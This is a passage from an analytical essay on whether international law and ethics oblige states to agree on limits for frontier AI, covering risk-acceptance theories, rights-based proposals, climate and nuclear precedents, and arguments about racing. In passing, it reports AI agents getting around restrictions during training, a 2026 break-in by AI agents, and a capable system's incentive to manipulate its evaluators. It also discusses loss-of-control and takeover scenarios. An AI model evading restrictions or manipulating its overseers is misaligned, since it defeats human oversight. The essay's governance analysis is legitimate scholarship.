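Nozick also thought that those who forbid an activity for their own safety sometimes have to compensate the people they stop. Someone with epilepsy who may not drive deserves help getting around, because driving is an ordinary part of life. Someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people deserves no compensation. Training a superintelligence is closer to the roulette, so AI companies would have a poor claim to compensation, though a clinic that lost the use of an ordinary AI tool would have a better one.

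In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk, but one that can be overridden. He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is permissible on this view because, although drivers endanger each other, nearly everyone benefits from roads and the same traffic rules apply to all. The benefits can justify a considerable danger. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) cite 36,868 deaths in American vehicle crashes in 2018, which is about one person in 9,000, or a risk of roughly 0.9% over an 80-year life.

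A 5% risk from AI would be more than five times as large, but under Hansson's test its size alone does not decide whether it is acceptable. If superintelligence cured ageing and the cure reached Lusaka, Bostrom's figures suggest that the teacher would gain far more than the risk took away. So far, though, nobody has promised the teacher any of this. A few companies choose the risk and will own the results, which is not a fair system. Frontier development therefore fails the test today. It might pass if developers had to follow common safety rules and share the benefits, so Hansson's view could support a treaty on those terms even better than it supports a ban.

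Oberdiek uses a contractualist standard to decide which risks are justifiable. Contractualists generally permit an action if it falls under a principle that no one could reasonably reject. The teacher could surely reject a principle that lets companies endanger everybody whenever they think it worthwhile. A principle that permits development after strict, independent checks is much harder to reject, particularly because a patient dying of an illness that better AI might cure has a strong reason to object to a long halt. Many people consider the teacher's complaint more serious than the patient's, because it is about someone creating a danger rather than about losing a possible rescue. But the difference does not seem large enough for every risk to the teacher to outweigh every chance of saving the patient.

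Reeves would have each person choose between policies without knowing whose place in society they will occupy. They would consider only their basic interests, such as life and health, and rely on the evidence that a responsible agency ought to have. The comparison would therefore include new medicines but not company profits. It remains open whether people should minimise the average risk or also care about how it is spread. Suppose one vaccine leaves everyone with a 10% chance of infection, while another leaves a tenth of the population with a 15% chance and the rest with 1%. The second has a lower average risk, at 2.4%, but leaves some people worse off. Extinction would kill everyone, including the developers, so the unfairness in that case lies mainly in who gets the benefits and who makes the decision.

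People choosing this way might accept some risk from AI for the sake of medicine, but they would have no reason to accept a risk that ordinary precautions could remove. The basic cybersecurity failures behind the 2026 break-in would therefore not pass Reeves's test, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

None of these tests requires zero risk, so they don't support an indefinite ban very well. They give much better support to a rule that nobody may go ahead until independent people have found the risk acceptable.

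### Rights as rules for the machines

Ondrej Bajgar, an AI researcher, and Jan Horenovsky, a legal scholar, also start from human rights but propose a very different international system. Under their proposal, every civilian AI system would have to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to education, because there is no reason every AI system should have to provide schooling. They also expect governments to agree more easily on negative rights, since they argue that even authoritarian governments would not want machines violating rights on their own initiative.

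States would list the protected rights in a convention, and courts or a specialised international agency would decide what counts as a violation. Developers would train AI systems to predict those decisions and reject any plan that carried too much risk of a violation. National legal systems would handle most enforcement against companies.

Bajgar and Horenovsky face Nozick's problem too, since a machine that had to avoid all risk could not do anything. Their solution is to allow a very small risk and attach a large penalty to violations. Suppose a system can earn at most R points for its task, and its designers will tolerate a chance of at most q of violating a right. The penalty must then be at least R/q. If R is 100 and q is one in a thousand, the penalty is 100,000 points. A plan with a one-in-500 chance of killing someone would have an expected penalty of 200 points, more than the system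 could earn by completing the task, so it would choose something else. (Bajgar and Horenovsky's formula divides by the probability that the system respects the right. This must be a slip, because the penalty would then be hardly larger than the reward.)

This proposal would not limit development. A company could train a model of any size, provided the model behaved. That is attractive if developers know how to make models behave, but the main reason for wanting a treaty is the fear that they do not. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions during training and testing, before any finished product existed. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a capable system would have an incentive to manipulate the people who judge it, and they call this one of the main open challenges for their proposal. They also set aside military systems, which may include some of the most dangerous AI.

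The two approaches could work together. An audit treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose needs some account of what an unacceptable model would do, and a short list of widely accepted rights would be a reasonable starting point. Auditors would still need the power to stop a model they could not show to be safe.

### The rights that limits would restrict

A treaty would also restrict people's rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that most human rights are qualified, meaning that governments may restrict them to protect other rights or the public interest. The right not to be tortured is a rare exception. Courts often use a proportionality test to judge such restrictions. They usually consider whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it would serve that aim, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right.

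Freedom of enterprise is the weakest of the competing claims, because a company's interest in building a larger model matters much less than a stranger's interest in staying alive. Governments already stop companies from selling untested drugs, and Shue holds that people must be ready to give up anything except their own basic rights when others' basic rights depend on it.

Freedom of research deserves more protection, because scientists need to be able to ask questions that governments dislike. The strictest draft, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid whole lines of research and monitor the people capable of doing it. Besides security, Shue counts some liberties as basic, including freedom of movement and a say in the decisions that govern one's life. Surveillance of scientists could easily threaten these liberties if a government used it against critics. Under a proportionality test, the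 draft's supporters would have to show that audits and limits on computing power are not enough. They may be able to show this if better methods would let developers reach superintelligence with little computing power, but they have to make that case separately.

The strongest competing claim comes from Shue's own theory, which treats subsistence as a right as basic as security. If limits on AI left people without food or essential medicine, supporters of the limits could not simply answer that safety comes first. The UN General Assembly also declared a right to development in 1986, and poorer countries could fairly object if rich countries stopped the technology just as it became useful to poorer ones.

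How serious this conflict is depends on what a treaty forbids. People mostly go hungry because of poverty and war, and existing AI can help farmers and doctors. Limits that left today's systems in use and exempted medical research would take little away from anyone's subsistence at first, but the loss could be much greater over several decades. On Shue's account, governments that imposed such a long halt would have to make sure that poor people's health did not suffer as a result. Benefit-sharing would therefore be part of the argument from rights as well as an incentive to sign.

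### A duty of care or a duty to sign

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that all of this shows only that states must be careful. Reeves compares human rights duties to the standard of care in negligence law, under which a person must take reasonable precautions. A government could do that through its own laws, by licensing developers, testing their models and making them pay for the damage they cause. If the American and Chinese governments both did so, the teacher in Lusaka might be quite safe without any treaty.

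Reeves's examples show that the duty can be demanding. A state does not violate human rights just because one resident kidnaps and tortures a neighbour, but it does if similar crimes keep happening in a region where it fails to investigate them reliably. By the same reasoning, one break-in by AI agents might be mainly the company's failure, but governments now know about the first and would find it harder to excuse a second under the same weak rules.

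Domestic law may still not be enough. Each government may hesitate to restrain its companies because it expects rivals to go ahead, leaving the danger to the teacher in place even though every government would rather reduce it. Shue's duty to design institutions that remove such incentives applies here. If only joint limits can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, taking reasonable care includes trying to get them.

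The argument supports little more than a duty to try to reach an agreement. A government cannot be obliged to get another country to sign, and a duty to negotiate seriously does not require it to accept whatever text results. *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions* similarly argues from people's rights to basic necessities to a collective obligation, and then to a duty on individuals to support certain institutions. Even if that is right, people can support creating an institution and still disagree about what powers it should have.

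Unlike the American government, the Zambian government cannot make a developer in California more careful, so pressing for international limits is one of the few ways it can protect its people. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would have a seat on the council that sets those limits only if the United States and China chose to admit it. A government could therefore take its people's right to security seriously and still refuse to sign the draft.

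## What international law already requires

A legal duty to be careful constrains a government more than a moral one, because other states can hold the government to account instead of leaving it to decide how much care is enough. If international law already obliges states to keep dangerous AI in check, a treaty would mostly specify what that obligation requires. If it doesn't, a state can refuse to sign without breaking any rule.

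States owe each other duties under treaties and customary international law. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it applies even to states that never signed a treaty. Writers on the law site Just Security argue that international law already covers AI, though they acknowledge that its enforcement mechanisms are "notoriously scarce". On the same site, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. These arguments can both be right, since a rule may apply to AI and still be too vague to constrain anyone.

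Supporters of a treaty can draw on three bodies of existing law: the rule against harming other states from one's own territory, the right to life, and the precautionary principle.

### Harm across borders

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The two governments went to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the damage, although a private company ran the smelter. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them.

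The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court ruled that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

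In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned these principles into 19 draft articles on hazardous activities. Its definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, which makes it relevant to the debate about superintelligence. Under the articles, a state should assess a hazardous project before authorising it, notify the states it might affect and consult them. Those states have no veto, so if consultations fail, the project can go ahead as long as the host state takes their interests into account. The host may also withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, an exception that governments with AI companies would surely use. States have never made the articles into a treaty, but courts cite them.

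The International Court of Justice gave the fullest recent account of the rule in July 2025, when it answered questions from the UN General Assembly about climate change (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Advisory opinions are not binding, but *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes this one as authoritative guidance on obligations that are binding.

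The judges described a duty of due diligence that applies before any damage has happened. A state must use all the means it has to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states, but it does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. It has to regulate private companies as well as its own agencies, enforce those regulations, assess risks in advance and look for the scientific information it needs. A state owes more care when the harm is more probable or more serious, and richer states owe more than poorer ones.

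If the same standard covers frontier AI, the United States and China owe more care than any other state because they have both the money and the laboratories. Under that standard, neither could defend letting companies train whatever they like without an assessment. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to an expected 8.2 million deaths. The Court told states to consider probability and severity together, though it did not prescribe this calculation, and a risk of that size is hard to call insignificant.

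The Court expects states to use readily available technology against a risk. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that developers can work under constraints that others can verify and independently audit. If that is right, a government cannot excuse itself by saying it has no practical way to control AI development.

AI is in one way an easier case than climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, and some governments told the Court that the rule could not apply to harm with so many causes. The judges disagreed, but a training run does not even raise the problem, because it takes place in particular data centres under the authority of particular governments. Nor can those governments easily plead ignorance. OpenAI has published its account of the 2026 break-in, and the UN's scientific panel has explained what it means. (The break-in itself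 is a poor example of harm to another state, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies.)

The rule is also weakest where harm is not physical and where a danger is only suspected. The Court was discussing the environment, and the Commission limited its articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". That covers a poisoned river and perhaps a sabotaged power station, but probably not an emptied bank account. *Corfu Channel* has no such limit, but Albania knew about actual mines, whereas a state may only suspect that a future AI system could be dangerous.

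The other difficulty is that there is no consensus about loss of control of AI comparable to the one about climate change. The judges called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" after finding that the risk was "indisputably established", and they relied on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel. States therefore probably owe less care over AI than over emissions, at least for now. But they must actively seek the information they need, so they cannot keep the standard low by declining to investigate. This means the US government would have trouble justifying a system in which a company decides how much of the evidence about its own models outsiders may see.

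### The right to life

Shue argued that everyone has a moral right to physical security. The nearest legal equivalent is the right to life in article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from other threats. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the covenant, said that states must act with due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from companies, and may violate the right even if nobody dies. This is close to Reeves's view that human rights protect people against risk itself. The comment is influential but does not bind states.

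The European Court of Human Rights has used two tests for how much evidence a state needs before it must act. The stricter one comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family said the police should have prevented the attack. The judges asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people, and decided that neither was true. The risk from superintelligence would not meet this test today, because nobody can say when superintelligence will arrive or show that it is about to kill anyone.

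The other test applies to dangerous activities. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. A state that allows a dangerous activity has to regulate its licensing, operation, security and supervision, whether or not it can identify the people at risk.

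Frontier AI resembles the rubbish tip case more than the obsessed teacher case, because the danger comes from an industrial activity that governments permit, it threatens the general public, and experts have warned about it. But the Turkish case differs in that the judges ruled after a disaster had happened, and the risk of methane exploding was already well understood.

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) is a better guide to dangers that lie mostly in the future. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to deadly heatwaves. The European Court agreed by 16 votes to 1. Switzerland had missed its past targets and had never properly worked out how much it could still emit. The judges rejected the argument that one small country's emissions make no difference, holding that each state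 is responsible for its own share. But they based the decision on the right to private and family life and left open whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

The ruling shows that judges will sometimes order a government to adopt a serious plan against a global danger. The judges left Switzerland much of the choice of means, and they could again rely on settled science. A court that applied the same reasoning to AI might require a government to have a system for controlling the risk, but would be unlikely to set a specific limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP.

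All these cases concerned people living in the state they complained about, but the teacher in Lusaka does not live in the United States. The covenant requires a state to protect individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice reads this as including people abroad when a state exercises jurisdiction there, as an occupying power does. Training a model in California does not give the US government that kind of authority over Lusaka.

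Some bodies have gone further. The Human Rights Committee holds that states must regulate companies at home whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people outside it. The European Court refused to go this far. On the same day as the Swiss ruling, it dismissed a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries, partly because the other 32 had no jurisdiction over them. The International Court of Justice did not settle the matter in its climate opinion because it found that it did not need to.

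Human rights treaties also do little to bind the leading AI powers. The United States joined the covenant in 1992 but has long maintained that the treaty gives it no duties to people outside American territory. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified. Neither country lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee or belongs to the European or American human rights conventions. The right to life is also customary law, so it binds both countries anyway, but no court can hear a claim from the teacher.

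This problem matters less for extinction than for smaller harms. A system that killed everyone would kill about 340 million people in the United States, to whom the American government clearly owes a duty under the covenant. The controls that would protect them would also protect the teacher. But if a cyberattack harmed only Zambians, the teacher's legal position would be weak.

### The precautionary principle

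The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". The declaration is not legally binding, so Principle 15 binds states only if it has become customary law or part of a treaty.

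Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle has become customary international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) collects the evidence on both sides. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general rule of law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend" toward making it custom. The tribunal added that a state sponsoring seabed mining fails in due diligence if it ignores plausible signs of danger. The International Court of Justice endorsed this point in its climate opinion, but treated precaution as a guide to applying other rules rather than a separate duty. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment, while others point to its use in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food.

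People who invoke the principle may also mean different things by it. In its weakest form, it permits a government to act on uncertain evidence. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from respected sources. A country that barred foreign AI models until they passed a safety test could use this argument if someone challenged the measure under trade law.

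A more demanding version obliges governments to act, as the law of the sea tribunal held for seabed mining. The most demanding version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Druzin and colleagues favour it for AI because developers hold most of the information about their products. One judge of the International Court of Justice, Christopher Weeramantry, made the same argument about French nuclear tests in 1995. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this version does not yet have enough international support, and the Court declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 case about a pulp mill. A rule requiring developers to show that their systems are safe would therefore have to be created by treaty.

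### Joining precaution to the right to life

The main argument of Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors in Hong Kong, combines the two:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the chance is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and covers grave dangers of every kind.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people against foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.
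4. Precaution helps to decide which threats count, so a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to scientific uncertainty.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, and cooperate with each other in doing so.

The combination is clever because each rule makes up for something the other lacks. Precaution gives governments guidance on how to handle uncertainty, but few courts can enforce it by itself. Human rights law has courts and committees that hear complaints, but judging by *Osman*, they may ignore a danger until it is immediate. Druzin and colleagues hope campaigners will bring cases about AI as they have about the climate.

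Their account of the case law is somewhat optimistic. They note that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years, which shows that a danger need not be imminent for the committee to consider it. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It did find that Australia had violated their rights to family life and culture. A government could similarly argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence, although it would have to explain how it planned to use that time.

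It is also uncertain whether the precautionary rule extends from the environment to AI. The committee endorsed precaution in General Comment 36 when discussing environmental damage and climate change. Druzin and colleagues answer that governments adopted precaution to protect people, and that it would be strange to protect them from the uncertain risks of chemicals but not those of machines. That is a good reason for courts to extend the rule, but it does not prove that states have already accepted the extension.

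A more basic objection is that regulation and inaction both carry risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this makes a strong version of the precautionary principle paralysing. Critics of AI regulation apply his argument to medicine and economic growth, which regulation could hold back. John McGinnis, for instance, contrasts AI's "certainty of substantial benefits" with a danger on which there is no consensus.

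Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, which is different from weighing costs against benefits. A government looking for a cost-effective measure first decides how safe people should be and then finds the cheapest way to achieve that. They add that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, where he thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense".

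This does not fully answer the objection, because someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. The right to life makes that decision harder. Druzin and colleagues cite the dangers listed in General Comment 36 to show that states must deal with threats that no human directs. The list includes AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. If states have a duty to protect people from those diseases, a government that blocks an AI system capable of curing them has to justify doing so under the same right.

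A court could give extra weight to avoiding extinction, because a government can reverse a policy that proves too cautious but cannot reverse extinction. Like the moral arguments, this reasoning supports audits better than a halt lasting decades.

Existing law already contains much of what Scholefield and colleagues want. A state that hosts frontier developers probably has to assess the risks, supervise the companies and warn other countries. A treaty could specify which models those duties cover and who does the testing. The fixed cap, the ban on research and the inspections by foreign officials in the draft by Scher and colleagues have no equivalent in international law, so states that accepted them would be taking on new obligations.

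### From care at home to agreement abroad

A duty to regulate companies at home does not by itself require a government to sign an international agreement. But the International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that states also have a customary duty to cooperate, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. This duty to cooperate is best established for the environment, though the UN Charter also commits states to cooperate on international problems in general.

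Cooperating, negotiating and concluding a treaty are different obligations, and people who say that states "must agree" on AI often run them together.

| Duty | What a state has to do | How it would break the duty | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cooperate | Share information about risks, consult others and try in good faith to find some form of joint action | Ignoring other states' concerns | Custom, or a treaty |
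| To negotiate | Hold meaningful talks on a particular subject and be willing to reconsider its position | Refusing to talk, or talking with no intention of moving | A specific promise, normally in a treaty |
| To reach a result | Pursue the talks until they achieve the result described | Letting the talks drift indefinitely | Very rare; nuclear disarmament is the main example |
| To conclude a treaty | Accept a binding text | Declining to sign or ratify | Only a prior binding promise to do so |

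A case about a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, shows the limits of cooperation. In 2001, Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop the United Kingdom from starting the plant. The judges ordered both governments to exchange information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them, but they let the plant open. On that precedent, Zambia might be able to insist that the United States tell it about the dangers of a new model and listen to its objections, but it could not make the company stop training.

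Similarly, the judges wrote in the climate opinion that states "are not required to conclude treaties" but must make good-faith efforts toward appropriate collective action. They also held that a state outside the climate treaties may be able to meet its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, they held, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies are lawful. If courts applied this to AI, a state could refuse a treaty it considered badly designed, but would then have to offer some other way of controlling the danger.

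### How far a duty to negotiate goes

The strongest duty to negotiate in international law concerns nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to acquire these weapons, while five kept the ones they had. In return, article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The General Assembly later asked the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons were legal at all. The court's advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), found no comprehensive ban. It held that using or threatening to use the weapons would generally be unlawful, but the judges could not decide about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The factsheet *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical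 Will, goes a little too far in saying the court found the weapons themselves "generally illegal". Governments that regard AI as vital to their survival may hope a court would be similarly undecided about AI.

The judges did hold unanimously, though, that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations" on complete nuclear disarmament. They saw this as an obligation to achieve a precise result, so taking part in talks was not enough. But no state can reach an agreement alone, and each can blame the others for failing to reach one.

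Countries without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty banning them in 2017, building partly on the 1996 opinion, and it entered into force in January 2021 (Peace and Health Blog, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined. States without frontier AI could write a similar treaty, but the states that have it, whose participation would matter most, might also refuse to join.

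The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear bombs between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the duty at the International Court of Justice. In 2014 it filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. India and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Marshall Islands argued that the duty had become customary law and applied to them too.

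The judges dismissed all three cases in 2016 without deciding that question. They ruled that the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough beforehand for a legal dispute to exist. The vote in the British case was eight to eight, and the Court's president broke the tie.

A state bringing such a case about AI would have no article VI to rely on, and diplomatic statements are a poor substitute. In 2018 the same Court decided that Chile had no duty to negotiate with Bolivia over access to the Pacific, despite decades of declarations and exchanges in which Chile had expressed willingness to talk. The appeal that Finland and Norway led in September 2026, and the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to later that month, are therefore unlikely to oblige anyone to negotiate limits. Governments that want such a duty could create one in a short, separate treaty, which would be much easier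 to agree on than a cap on computing power.

Jurisdiction would also be an obstacle. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that the International Court of Justice held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. If this principle extended to AI, Zambia might be able to complain about American policy without first suffering damage. But the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has not given its own, so neither would have to appear.

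The General Assembly could instead ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI. This wouldn't require the consent of the United States or China, and neither could veto it. Small island states led the campaign that produced the climate request in March 2023, and the judges answered 28 months later. An opinion on AI could settle whether the no-harm rule covers damage done through computer networks, and how much evidence of danger triggers a duty to act. The states that asked would also be taking a risk, because the judges might find the duty weaker than supporters of a treaty now claim.

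## Whether a treaty would make states safer than racing or deterrence

A state with no legal duty to sign a treaty will mainly want to know whether signing would make its own people safer. Instead of signing, it could try to build superintelligence before its rivals do, or threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close. People who favour these options tend to think signing a treaty is naive, because a treaty depends on adversaries keeping their word.

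### The case for racing

Advocates of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a military advantage so large that no other state could resist it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing roughly human-level AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

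Superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, which works because no attacker can expect to destroy all of an enemy's weapons before the enemy launches some of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how superintelligence might find submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or design defences that shoot down the remaining missiles. A state might also gain these capabilities quickly. A company could run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if they only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

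Who wins the race also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and American advocates of racing would rather accept some risk themselves than let the Chinese government have that power.

A treaty could make matters worse if only the honest side kept it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. If China did the same with AI while the United States complied, the Americans would lose their lead because of the treaty. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) points out that China has the same reason to fear secret work in American laboratories.

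Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of why it can look rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad would build, because waiting carries twice the risk.

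The result depends heavily on treating domination as no better than extinction. Suppose instead that American officials consider Chinese domination a third as bad, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The risk of waiting, measured in equivalent chances of extinction, is then

20% × (10% + 90% × ⅓) = 8%,

which is less than the 10% risk of building. These officials should wait even without a treaty.

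A treaty would change the 20% figure. Even officials who consider domination as bad as extinction would be safer under a treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10%. The treaty could therefore leave some chance of cheating, as long as successful cheating was less likely than the disasters that racing would risk.

### The dangers of winning

Katzke and Futerman argue that those disasters follow from the racers' own assumptions. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care most about survival.

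If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. It could attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope that the Americans would not respond with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, none of them promising:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to race either.
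- The United States might hide its progress. That would be hard, given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved.
- China might hold back because it expects to win. The race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese agents can steal the model, the Americans gain no lasting lead, and if the agents cannot steal it, China is more tempted to attack.

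This probably overstates how readily governments start preventive wars. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but it never attacked. It had also left the Soviet programme alone while only Americans had the bomb. Leaders would probably be even less sure about a superintelligence that did not yet exist. Still, even a small chance of war can affect the decision. If racing also carries a 5% chance of a war as bad as the other outcomes, the total risk in the example rises from 10% to 14.5%, and a treaty would be worth having even with a good deal more cheating.

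The argument about loss of control is stronger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is overall, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers are right that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. To gain one, the winner's system would have to pull ahead of every rival and every alliance of rivals. That probably requires very rapid improvement, so developers would have to control something far more capable than anything they had tested, with little time to work out how. Competition would push them to spend less of that time on safety. If they lost control of a system that could defeat every foreign army, it could also defeat their own country's army.

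That last step assumes a system that acts on its own. An AI that only designed a better missile defence for people to build might provide much of the same advantage with less danger. But Katzke and Futerman expect much of superintelligence's military value to come from autonomy, and AI companies are already building agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think people would probably lose control if a state handed AI research over to AI systems and let them run at full speed. They also worry that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a risk of 10% or more. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

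Even if a superintelligence obeyed orders, somebody would have to give them, perhaps the head of a company or a handful of security officials. Katzke and Futerman argue that these people would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Legislators would also have little chance to prevent one if the project were secret and hurried. This risk matters to anyone who wants to race in order to protect democracy. But a president or party leader who expected to control the system might find that power attractive, so the danger gives citizens and legislators a better reason to want a treaty than it gives the leaders who would negotiate one.

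### If the lead is slower or smaller

All of this assumes a sudden and overwhelming advantage. Superintelligence might instead spread gradually through armies and economies, as electricity did, or it might give its owner a large advantage that left other countries' nuclear weapons intact. In these cases, some of the three dangers would shrink more than others.

| Danger | Sudden, decisive lead | Slower lead | Smaller lead |
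|---|---|---|---|
| War | Rivals have a strong reason to attack early | Rivals have time to catch up or negotiate, but also more time to attack | Much lower, because nuclear weapons still protect the loser |
| Loss of control | Little time for testing, and disastrous if it happens | More time for testing, if competitors allow it | Probably less severe, though accidents could still kill many people |
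| Concentrated power | A few people could overpower everyone else | Courts and legislatures have time to respond | Hardly reduced, because domestic opponents have no nuclear weapons |

Katzke and Futerman reply that a slow or small advantage also gives states much less reason to race. Rivals could roughly keep pace by developing their own systems, and if one state seemed to be gaining a permanent lead, the others would see it coming and interfere. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, so they think advocates of racing exaggerate the benefits of winning. They also think that racing would make nuclear crises more likely and hinder safety research, and that cooperation could provide most of what racers want at far lower risk.

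This reply doesn't cover lesser forms of dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A government might reasonably race for that, because it would not threaten a nuclear-armed rival's survival in the same way and the rival would have less reason to start a war over it. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore does not show that every AI race is self-defeating. But a government that would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe to avoid permanent subjugation should accept only a far smaller chance for a better cyberweapon. When the prize is smaller, the case for racing is weak unless the danger is smaller by at least as much.

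A state can accept a treaty and still compete with its rivals in other ways. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of staying ahead of China in technology. A treaty that restricted only the most dangerous projects would leave both countries free to compete over drones, chips and medicine.

### Whether any government wants such a system

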